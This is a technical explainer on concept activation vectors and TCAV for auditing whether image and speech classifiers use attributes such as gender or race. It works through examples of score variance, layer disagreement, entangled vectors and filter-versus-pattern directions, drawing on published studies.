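The examples are the only definition of the concept. If most of the women in the example photographs are in kitchens, the CAV will point partly towards kitchens. A simple check is to sort new images by how closely their activations line up with the CAV, then look at both ends of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties. Sorting pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO" brought up pinstripes, so that CAV probably reflected suits or ties.

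The comparison examples also affect what a CAV represents. A classifier could tell photographs of women from random images just by detecting people. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which replace the random images with examples of a second concept. Training on women against men gives a vector that points from "male" to "female", and most of what the two sets share cancels out. With three or more related concepts, each is compared with examples of all the others. For example, stripes are compared with dotted and meshed textures. A relative CAV is usually the better choice for a protected attribute, though its score can't show the effect of either group alone.

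Several kinds of classifier work. The original code uses a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Logistic regression is also common. The simplest method uses no classifier and subtracts the average activations of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites tests in which this method was 46 times faster on average.

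### What the classifier's accuracy shows

The classifier used to compute a CAV is a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed such probes to follow information through a network, and found that linear separability rises steadily from layer to layer. They attribute this to the last layer, which has to separate the classes linearly.

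An attribute that the network was never trained to separate may not become easier to detect in higher layers. Kim and colleagues found that probes recognised colours well at every depth, but objects and people better in the higher layers. An attribute can also become harder to detect with depth. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) audited a system that uses the speech model Whisper to grade learners of English from recordings and transcripts. A linear probe recovered the speaker's gender from the 2,048 numbers that enter the system's final scoring layers with 85% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for women and men. Balanced accuracy was only 62% from the 64 numbers one step later. An auditor should therefore test several layers.

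The 85% accuracy is probably too high. Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same speakers they used to train the probe, and only 1,256 of these had a gender label. With 2,048 numbers per speaker, a linear classifier can usually separate that many speakers into any two groups, even random ones, unless its weights are constrained. Their classifier did penalize large weights. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring accuracy on examples held back from training.

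Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Genre* (2025), which looks for demographic bias in music models, treats a CAV with low accuracy as unreliable but warns that the concept may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't capture. In the chest X-ray networks described earlier, for example, a nonlinear probe could still read a patient's sex after the researchers had removed the linear trace.

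### From the direction to a score

Accuracy shows whether a layer tracks the attribute. To find out whether the network uses it, TCAV measures what happens to a prediction when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Let a be the layer's activations for an input x, let hₖ(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes from them for class k, and let v be the CAV. The sensitivity of the prediction to the concept is the directional derivative

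S(x) = lim (ε→0) [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε = ∇hₖ(a) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ(a) lists how fast the class score rises as each activation increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products gives the derivative. If it is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the class score for that input.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which the derivative is positive:

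TCAV score = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

Here Xₖ is the set of inputs that belong to class k, and the bars count inputs. Take a layer of two units, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and a class with four inputs:

| Input | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
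| 4 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.20 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for almost every input, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means the concept lowers the class score. But *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that derivatives of exactly zero also count as "not positive", so a concept with no effect would score 0 too.

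The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it would still be 0.75 if every gradient in the table shrank a thousandfold. Captum, a software library that includes TCAV, also offers a magnitude score, which divides the sum of the positive derivatives by the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. In the example this is 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.83, and it would not change either, because it is also a ratio. The average derivative would fall from 0.2 to 0.0002. An auditor who wants to know how much a concept matters should report the average derivative next to the score, and compare it with the average derivative for a concept that ought to matter.

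The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it can miss large differences in their size. In the toy bird classifier, the waterbird score is A + 2B − 2C, so the gradient is (1, 2, −2) for every image. The derivative is 1 along the direction for the bird's body, (1, 0, 0), and 2.83 along the direction for the background, which is (0, 1, −1) scaled to length 1. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, although a step along the background direction has almost three times the effect. In any layer that feeds straight into a linear prediction layer, all inputs have the same gradient for a given class, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

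Even a model that has learned nothing can get strong TCAV scores. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained a skin-image classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Its raw output varied little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for real melanoma classifiers. Yet its largest TCAV effect was 83% as large as the typical real classifier's.

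The derivative also describes only the effect of a tiny step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) explains that TCAV in effect replaces the upper part of the network with a linear approximation around each input. Removing an attribute altogether is a much larger step and may have a different effect.

The speech audit shows why accuracy and sensitivity need separate measurements. Because the graders output a number instead of a class, Labroo and colleagues measured the angle between the CAV and the gradient. On their scale, 1 means no effect, values below 1 mean the attribute raises the grade, and values above 1 mean it lowers the grade. At the layer where the probe recovered gender with 85% accuracy, the sensitivity was 1.02. A random direction in a layer of 2,048 numbers would typically score about that far from 1, so there is no sign that the grader used gender.

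A second grading model, built on the language model BERT, received only transcripts. In its last hidden layer, a probe recognised Dutch speakers with only 66% accuracy, but the sensitivity was 0.52, well below 1 even for a layer of only 20 numbers. The model's apparent preference for Dutch speakers may be fair, because human examiners also gave them higher marks, by 0.82 points on a scale of 0 to 6. The vector may partly represent good English. The gender probe in the same layer was only 52% accurate, so its vector hardly represents gender. The sensitivity of 1.11 for "female" is therefore weak evidence of a slight bias against women, whose marks from human examiners equalled those of men.

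### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random comparison images, which gives 500 CAVs and 500 TCAV scores. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. They halve the significance threshold, as a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses, and discard any CAV that fails the test.

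The test proved useful on the class "zebra". In one layer, the concept "dotted" got a high score, even though zebras have stripes. The test rejected the CAVs in that layer, and "striped" was the most important concept in every layer that passed.

Running fewer random experiments saves time, but two are too few to show that a score is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. The example in the code repository for *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* uses two, which is enough only to show how the software works.

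With 500 runs, even very small effects become significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 differs from 0.5 with t = 0.02 / (0.1 / √500) = 4.5, which is significant even though the concept has almost no consistent effect. The retraining also changes only the comparison images, so the test can't reveal a bias in the concept images, such as all the women in them standing in kitchens.

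### Biases in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. Many results were unsurprising. For example, "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Mucsányi and colleagues note that "green" also mattered for fire engines, and suspect that the training pictures came mostly from countries where fire engines are red or green.

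Gender and race both affected predictions, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise them. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The race concept's score rose in layers closer to the output, which influence predictions more directly, whereas textures such as stripes already had an effect in earlier layers.

The ping-pong result supported an observation that Stock and Cisse (2017) had made in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* without looking inside a network. They found that classifiers very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball". In the class "basketball", about 53% of the training images showed at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. These shares were 78% and 44% among the images that the network classified most robustly, and about 20% and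 90% among those whose classification was easiest to overturn. Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the skin color of the people. The network labelled every picture of a black person "basketball" and gave the other pictures different labels.

The photographs show a difference in the network's actual predictions but not where in the network it arises. TCAV shows that a direction in a particular layer affects the class score, but it doesn't measure how many people the network misclassifies as a result. To find that out for "apron", the auditor would still have to compare how often the network recognises aprons on men and on women. Neither result separates race from red clothing, and the two may well appear together in pictures of table tennis.

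A TCAV result is more convincing when it matches errors people have observed independently. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease had a relatively high TCAV score. The model did often mistake level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

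### Tests with a known answer

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced the correct caption with a given probability, up to 100%. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture.

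Each class had one CAV made from its pictures and another made from images that kept the caption but had all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high in each. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions did better on pictures without captions and also had higher TCAV scores for the picture.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to answer the same question using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Each person saw maps for one of the networks, made with two methods, and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is a serious problem for saliency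 maps, but the experiment didn't test whether people understand TCAV scores any better.

A harder test gave more mixed results. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four signs that doctors look for in moles, such as an irregular network of pigment. They paired training images with and without the sign so that both images in a pair had the same melanoma label and were nearly alike in six other signs. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the right sign had the highest score and that score differed significantly from that of random CAVs.

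TCAV passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks but failed for all four vision transformers, a newer type of network. Captum's version of TCAV, with its default settings, failed on all three classifiers tested, and 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. A rival method used an image generator to vary one sign at a time and recorded how each classifier responded. It identified the right sign in all 16 classifiers.

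These classifiers should have been easy cases, since each had been trained on a single sign. Before relying on a TCAV score, an auditor could run a similar control by training a network of the same type to detect the suspected attribute and checking that TCAV finds that attribute.

### From directions back to units

An auditor who has found a direction may want to know which units contribute to it, perhaps to switch them off. The CAV's weights are hard to use for this because they are usually spread over many units. In a convolutional layer, each unit also has a separate weight for every position on its activation map, so a 13 by 13 map gives 169 weights per unit.

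A large weight doesn't make a unit the bearer of the concept either. Suppose unit P responds to both water and bright light, and unit Q responds only to light:

| Image | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright forest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark lake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright lake | 2 | 1 | 1 |

P alone can't separate lakes from forests, because it equals 1 for both the bright forest and the dark lake. P − Q separates them perfectly, so a support vector machine produces the CAV (0.71, −0.71). Q gets as large a weight as P, although its average is 0.5 for both lakes and forests. The classifier uses Q only to cancel the effect of light on P. Subtracting the average activations for forests from those for lakes gives (1, 0) instead, which assigns the concept to P alone. A weight's size also depends on the unit's scale, since a unit with small activations needs a larger weight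 to have the same effect.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with weighted combinations of units to find out how many are needed to represent a concept. They used the Broden images from Network Dissection for two tasks. In the first, they turned each unit's activation map into a mask of ones and zeros, much as Network Dissection does, and learned one weight per unit so that the weighted sum reproduced the concept's outline. In the second, they used each unit's average activation to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

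In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units, combinations of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts in the outlining task and 88% in the prediction task. Of the 133 concepts for which combinations did worse at prediction, 103 had 20 training examples or fewer, so a single unit may be the safer choice when the probe dataset is small.

When Fong and Vedaldi then limited the number of units, outlining performance peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Prediction performance levelled off at about 50 units for most kinds of concept, but at only about 15 for scenes. Sixteen units became a standard baseline for objects, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of Net2Vec with that limit.

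A single unit often represents several concepts. One unit in that layer, for example, seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Switching it off to remove one concept could impair the network's recognition of the others.

Fong and Vedaldi suggest measuring a unit's share in a concept as |wₖ| / Σ|wⱼ|, its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the shares are 43% and 57%. This works better in the outlining task than it would for an ordinary CAV, because the masks put all units on the same scale. In that task, units with larger positive weights tended to match the concept better on their own, with a significant correlation for 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer. Large weights are therefore a reasonable way to pick candidates, but each candidate still needs to be tested individually, because a unit like Q could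 be among them.

These numbers also don't show how many units contain the concept. Even if 16 units are enough to recognise airplanes, many of the other 240 may also respond to airplanes. ResNet, for example, has dozens of "airplane" units.

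## When concept activation vector scores mislead

A TCAV score of 0.9 for "female" may not be clear evidence that a network uses gender. Another random sample of comparison images might have produced a score of 0.5. The photographs of women might have differed from the comparison images in more than gender. Even when the photographs are well chosen, a classifier can separate them accurately while its weights point in a different direction from the one for gender. An auditor can detect and reduce each of these faults, but not from the score alone.

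### Scores that change from run to run

A different random sample of comparison examples gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variability by adding up the variances of the vector's entries over repeated samples. They proved that, if the concept examples stay the same, the total shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, so ten times as many cut it to about a tenth. Their experiments on images, tables, text and vision-language models roughly matched this.

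The support vector machine benefited least from extra images. In the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted for one layer of a ResNet-50, increasing the number of comparison images from 10 to 300 reduces the variability by 95% for the difference of means and 86% for logistic regression, but only 37% for the support vector machine. The support vector machine's training is itself partly random, which may explain the remaining variability.

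In many settings, the variance of TCAV scores fell at first and then levelled off, even though the concept activation vectors (CAVs) kept improving. Wenkmann and Garreau put this down to borderline inputs, whose derivative along the CAV is close to zero.

A simple model from Schnoor and colleagues shows why more data doesn't help with these inputs. Let μ be the derivative that a perfectly estimated CAV would give for one input. With N examples, the measured derivative S varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N. TCAV counts only the sign of S, and the chance of a positive sign is

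P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If μ is positive, this chance approaches 1 as N grows. If μ is 0, it stays at 0.5 however large N becomes. Extra data brings S closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip.

The derivatives for borderline inputs also tend to change sign together, because they are all computed with the same CAV. Suppose a class has 100 inputs, of which 30 have clearly positive derivatives, 30 have clearly negative ones and 40 have derivatives that are zero apart from noise. If the signs of those 40 flipped independently, the score would nearly always fall between 0.44 and 0.56. But if the 40 inputs have similar gradients, their signs all flip at once, and the score can be 0.3 in one run and 0.7 in the next. The extreme case is the layer just before a linear prediction layer, where the score can only be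 0 or 1, and a concept with no effect gets one or the other at random.

Variation in TCAV scores between runs can affect an audit for gender bias. Wenkmann and Garreau computed CAVs for "male" and "female" in small networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they used a support vector machine, the variance of the TCAV score for "female" in one layer levelled off at about 0.07, a standard deviation of about 0.27. An auditor who ran the test once could easily get 0.77 or 0.23 when the long-run average was 0.5. When they used the difference of means, the variance in that layer levelled off at about 0.02.

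The usual remedy is to average the scores from several runs, each with its own comparison images. If the runs are independent, averaging s of them divides the variance by s. If a neutral concept scores 0 or 1 at random, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single run and 0.05 for the average of 100 runs. That average is therefore usually close to 0.5, the correct score for a neutral concept.

When comparison images are limited, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among many runs, with a modest number in each, to get a stable TCAV score. If the auditor instead needs a stable vector to correct the model, they recommend using all the images for a single CAV, computed as a difference of means.

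### A steady score can hide a tiny effect

TCAV scores don't measure the size of the derivatives, even when averaged over runs. In the formula above, the chance of a positive sign depends on μ only through the ratio μ/σ. A derivative of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0002 is therefore as likely to be positive as a derivative of 1 with a standard error of 0.2. If a t-test over many retrainings rejects 0.5, it shows that the sign persists when the comparison images change, but the effect may still be small.

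The score also depends on how the auditor divides the images. For an input with μ/σ = 0.1, a single CAV computed from 400 images gives a positive sign with probability Φ(2), or 0.98. If the auditor instead splits those images into 16 sets of 25 and computes a CAV from each, the probability for each CAV is Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and the average score for this input will be close to that. Two auditors with the same network, concept and images could therefore report quite different scores without either making a mistake.

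*α-TCAV*, the method that Schnoor and colleagues propose, replaces the yes-or-no vote of each input with a smooth one, Φ(αS). The number α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. As α approaches 0, every vote approaches 0.5, and as α grows without limit, the method turns back into ordinary TCAV. For a whole class, they divide each input's derivative by its own standard error before applying Φ. This is what happens to the four derivatives from the earlier worked example if each has a standard error of 0.2:

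| Derivative | Ordinary vote | Derivative / standard error | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.20 | 0 | −1 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.75 | | 0.67 |

Each smooth vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming no prior reason to expect either sign. To get the standard errors, the auditor estimates the covariance matrix of the CAV's entries and combines it with each input's gradient.

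Schnoor and colleagues also describe a smoother version, which multiplies the third column by 1/√(s − 1) before applying Φ. Under their model, this version has the same expected value as the average of s ordinary runs and about a third less variance, and it needs only one CAV. So they advise against splitting the images, contrary to Wenkmann and Garreau. The two recommendations suit different scores. Several runs are safer with ordinary yes-or-no votes, while smooth votes let the auditor use every image for one CAV.

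They tested both versions on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 repeated samples for each setting. Scores from the gentler version varied least, and those from ordinary TCAV varied most. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence to place in a score.

Smoothing leaves two problems. For a neutral concept, the probability version is equally likely to give an input any value between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29, which is lower than the 0.5 of an ordinary vote but still large. Dividing by the standard error also removes the size of the effect, so the derivatives of 1 and 0.001 above would still get the same vote.

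### Layers that disagree

More runs don't help if the vector represents something other than its label. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways this happens. The researchers built Elements, a set of artificial images in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object, so that they would know the right answers.

Suppose an auditor has a concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" in one layer and another in the next. The two are equivalent only if adding the first vector to its layer's activations changes the next layer's activations by exactly the second vector, for every input. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats with exactly the first CAV as its period, which is very unlikely in practice.

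ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, illustrates the problem. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 therefore raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0. No fixed change in the next layer can match both effects. When the researchers searched directly for a matching vector in a ResNet-50, the best one they found still left an error.

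Different layers can therefore give contradictory scores. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Accuracy for stripes was above 96% in all these layers, so an auditor can't use high accuracy to decide which layer's score to trust.

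To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted the share p of layers in which the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs, then computed |2(p − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight agree, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. An auditor who tests only one layer therefore risks reporting the wrong sign.

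*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the disagreement between layers by combining their CAVs into a single "global" vector. The method compresses each layer's CAV to a common length, trains a small network to bring the vectors for the same concept closer together, and merges them with a second network. It then translates the merged vector back into each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

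Those uniform scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because He and colleagues trained the merging network to make them uniform. The training minimises the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. It also keeps the merged vector close to the originals, which limits the distortion but doesn't test whether the scores are right. A method that gave every concept a score of 0.5 in every layer would also produce uniform scores, but they would be useless.

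Something like this may have happened in MobileNetV2, one of the three networks tested. For the class "honeycomb", ordinary TCAV gave average scores of 0.572 for "honeycombed" and 0.474 for "stratified". The new method gave 0.511 and 0.508. The scores became much steadier, but they no longer separated "honeycombed", which should matter to this class, from "stratified", which should not. In GoogLeNet, "honeycombed" rose from 0.836 to 0.897 and stayed well ahead. A network with a known answer, such as one trained on Elements, would be a better test than agreement between layers. Until a method passes such a test, the auditor should report the scores from several layers, including any that conflict.

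### Vectors that carry more than their label

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images containing that concept align with the CAV more than images without it. To produce entanglement, they trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles appeared only together.

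They compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors was zero or negative in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which is defined without reference to colour. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. In the second, "red" did too. The second network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used red. This is plausible but not certain. Perfect accuracy shows that red wasn't necessary, but every red object in the training data was a triangle,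 so the network may still have used red as extra evidence. TCAV can't distinguish these possibilities, but an auditor could do so by recolouring the triangles and recording whether the class score changes.

A gender CAV can become entangled in the same way. Suppose unit 1 outputs 1 for women and 0 for men, and unit 2 outputs 1 in kitchens and 0 elsewhere. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the probe dataset are in kitchens, the average activations are (1, 0.8) for women and (0, 0.2) for men. The difference is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the pure gender direction, (1, 0). A network that responds only to kitchens would then appear to respond to "female".

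Comparing women and men within each setting, then averaging the differences, removes the influence of kitchens. The difference is (1, 0) both among people in kitchens and among people elsewhere, so the average has no kitchen component. Schnoor and colleagues used this method in their bird experiment, where some attributes were more common in certain species. They computed the difference between birds with and without an attribute within each species, then averaged over species. The share of inputs with a positive derivative sometimes differed considerably from the share they got by pooling all the birds. Smooth votes did not reduce this gap, because they address only sampling noise.

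Balancing requires images that show one concept without the other. When red and triangles always occur together, as in the third version of Elements, the training data contains no such images. The auditor would have to make or collect them, and the network might have no separate direction for either concept.

Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. Their CAVs often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green". A vector for one racial group may stand partly for the absence of the others. If moving activations along that vector raises a class score, the auditor should check whether the network favours that group or disfavours another.

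### Vectors tied to a position

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a weight for every unit at every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues show this by computing the length of the vector of weights at each position, which they call the spatial norm. If a layer had two units, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 at one position, the norm there would be 0.5. When the concept appeared only on the left of the probe images, the norms on the right were close to zero, so whatever the network did on that side had almost no effect on the TCAV score.

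The spatial dependence of CAVs can be useful if the auditor plans for it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes and triangles on each side. The vectors for the left scored high, while those for the right often scored no better than random vectors. The network's response to these concepts therefore depended on their location, which a single CAV for "striped" would not have shown.

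For a protected attribute, accidental dependence on image position is the bigger danger. If the example photographs are all centred portraits, the gender CAV may have little weight near the edges and miss people who stand there in ordinary pictures. A map of the CAV's spatial norms would show this problem, and more varied photographs or random flips could reduce it.

### A melanoma classifier and its negative examples

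Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a more realistic case. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma (AUROC 0.91) and made CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. They added three possible spurious attributes: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 example images.

The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. The spurious attributes were much easier to classify, with 80–90% accuracy.

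The concept vectors looked wrong even though the TCAV scores looked reassuring. Irregular and atypical features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers with either set of negatives. But with the "absent" negatives, vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

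The likely cause is that both vectors shared the same negative images. Suppose the average activations are (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for no visible vessels. Subtracting the no-vessel average from the other two gives vectors of (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both vectors mostly represent the presence of vessels. A relative CAV, which compares irregular vessels directly with regular ones, gives (0, −2) and isolates the difference that matters to a doctor.

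Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, because one had poor accuracy and the other represented the wrong concepts. Consistency across layers did not rule out the second problem, since a vector can be mislabelled in the same way at every layer.

The spurious attributes had better vectors, but few of their results were conclusive. The weights for dark borders were concentrated at the top of the image. Flipping the probe images at random improved the classifiers' accuracy and made the scores significant in more layers, though it barely evened out the weights. There was weak evidence that the network used dark corners. The test for rulers was inconclusive because one layer showed a positive influence and another a negative one, and the classifiers' accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point.

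### Probe datasets and concepts that are hard to learn

Even careful labelling doesn't guarantee that two sets of images define the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, the image collection used in Network Dissection. The vectors detected their concepts well in images from their own dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

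Network Dissection's labels also depend on the dataset. Of 123 units that the researchers labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One unit was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets' contents are too different. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

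They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. In a bias audit, however, the training data may contain the correlation that the auditor wants to test, and a probe dataset that reproduced it would yield an entangled vector. The probe images should therefore match the training images in style, framing and quality, but balance the protected attribute against everything likely to accompany it. Repeating the test with a probe dataset from another source also helps, because a result that changes with the source can't yet be attributed to the network. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, so anyone who controls the probe data may be able to manipulate the result.

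Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks can use some of these concepts at all. An explanation such as "the network recognises bedrooms by their beds" assumes that beds are easier to recognise than bedrooms. To check, they trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on an existing network's features and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

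For example, the class "bathroom" had a recognition score of 43.3%, but one method explained it using concepts that were all harder to recognise: toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%).

The comparison somewhat favors the scene classes, because a whole network had learned them from a large dataset, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed features. A network could also use a faint, unreliable signal for "bed" without being able to detect beds well. Still, a concept that is hard to read from a layer produces a noisy CAV, and noise tends to pull an averaged TCAV score towards that of a random vector. In the melanoma case, rulers were far easier to read than blood vessel patterns. A low score for a hard concept may therefore reflect its noisy CAV, and the auditor should rank concepts by TCAV score only if their classifiers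 are about equally accurate.

### Filters and patterns

A vector can point the wrong way even when the probe dataset is perfect, because a linear classifier may put weight on units that have nothing to do with the concept, as it did with unit Q in the earlier example of lakes and forests. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such a vector a filter. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how the activations change when the concept is present:

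pattern = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here a stands for the activations, and t is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for examples without it. For two groups, the pattern points in the same direction as the difference between their average activations.

The two vectors can differ a lot. Take a layer of two units in which the concept raises the average of unit 1 by 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged. The pattern is (1, 0). Suppose that within each group both units have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, perhaps because both respond to brightness. The linear discriminant, a standard classifier for such data, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

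[[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]⁻¹ (1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

This filter points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the concept. Its negative weight on unit 2 cancels the shared brightness. If the activations are normally distributed and the two groups are equally large, the filter classifies 80% of examples correctly, compared with 69% for the pattern.

The filter can give the wrong answer when used as the direction for TCAV. Suppose the gradient of a class score is (0.5, 1). A small step along the pattern raises the score at a rate of 0.5. A step along the filter, scaled to length 1, changes it at a rate of (0.5 − 0.8) / 1.28 = −0.23. The auditor would report that the concept counts against the class when it counts in favour. More runs would make the auditor more certain of the wrong sign, and the classifier's higher accuracy would make the result look more trustworthy.

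Pahde and colleagues confirmed the difference in real networks by inserting their own concepts into images. They added a timestamp to some skin images, brightened some X-rays of hands, and drew artificial birds in which a single part, such as the wings, defined each class. They measured each concept's true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's filter was, but the filter separated the examples better. Putting all units on the same scale before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

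The units with the largest weights also differed between the pattern and the filter. For the timestamp, the pattern's top units responded to the timestamp, while some of the filter's top units responded to unrelated features. An auditor who wants to trace a direction back to individual units should therefore start from the pattern.

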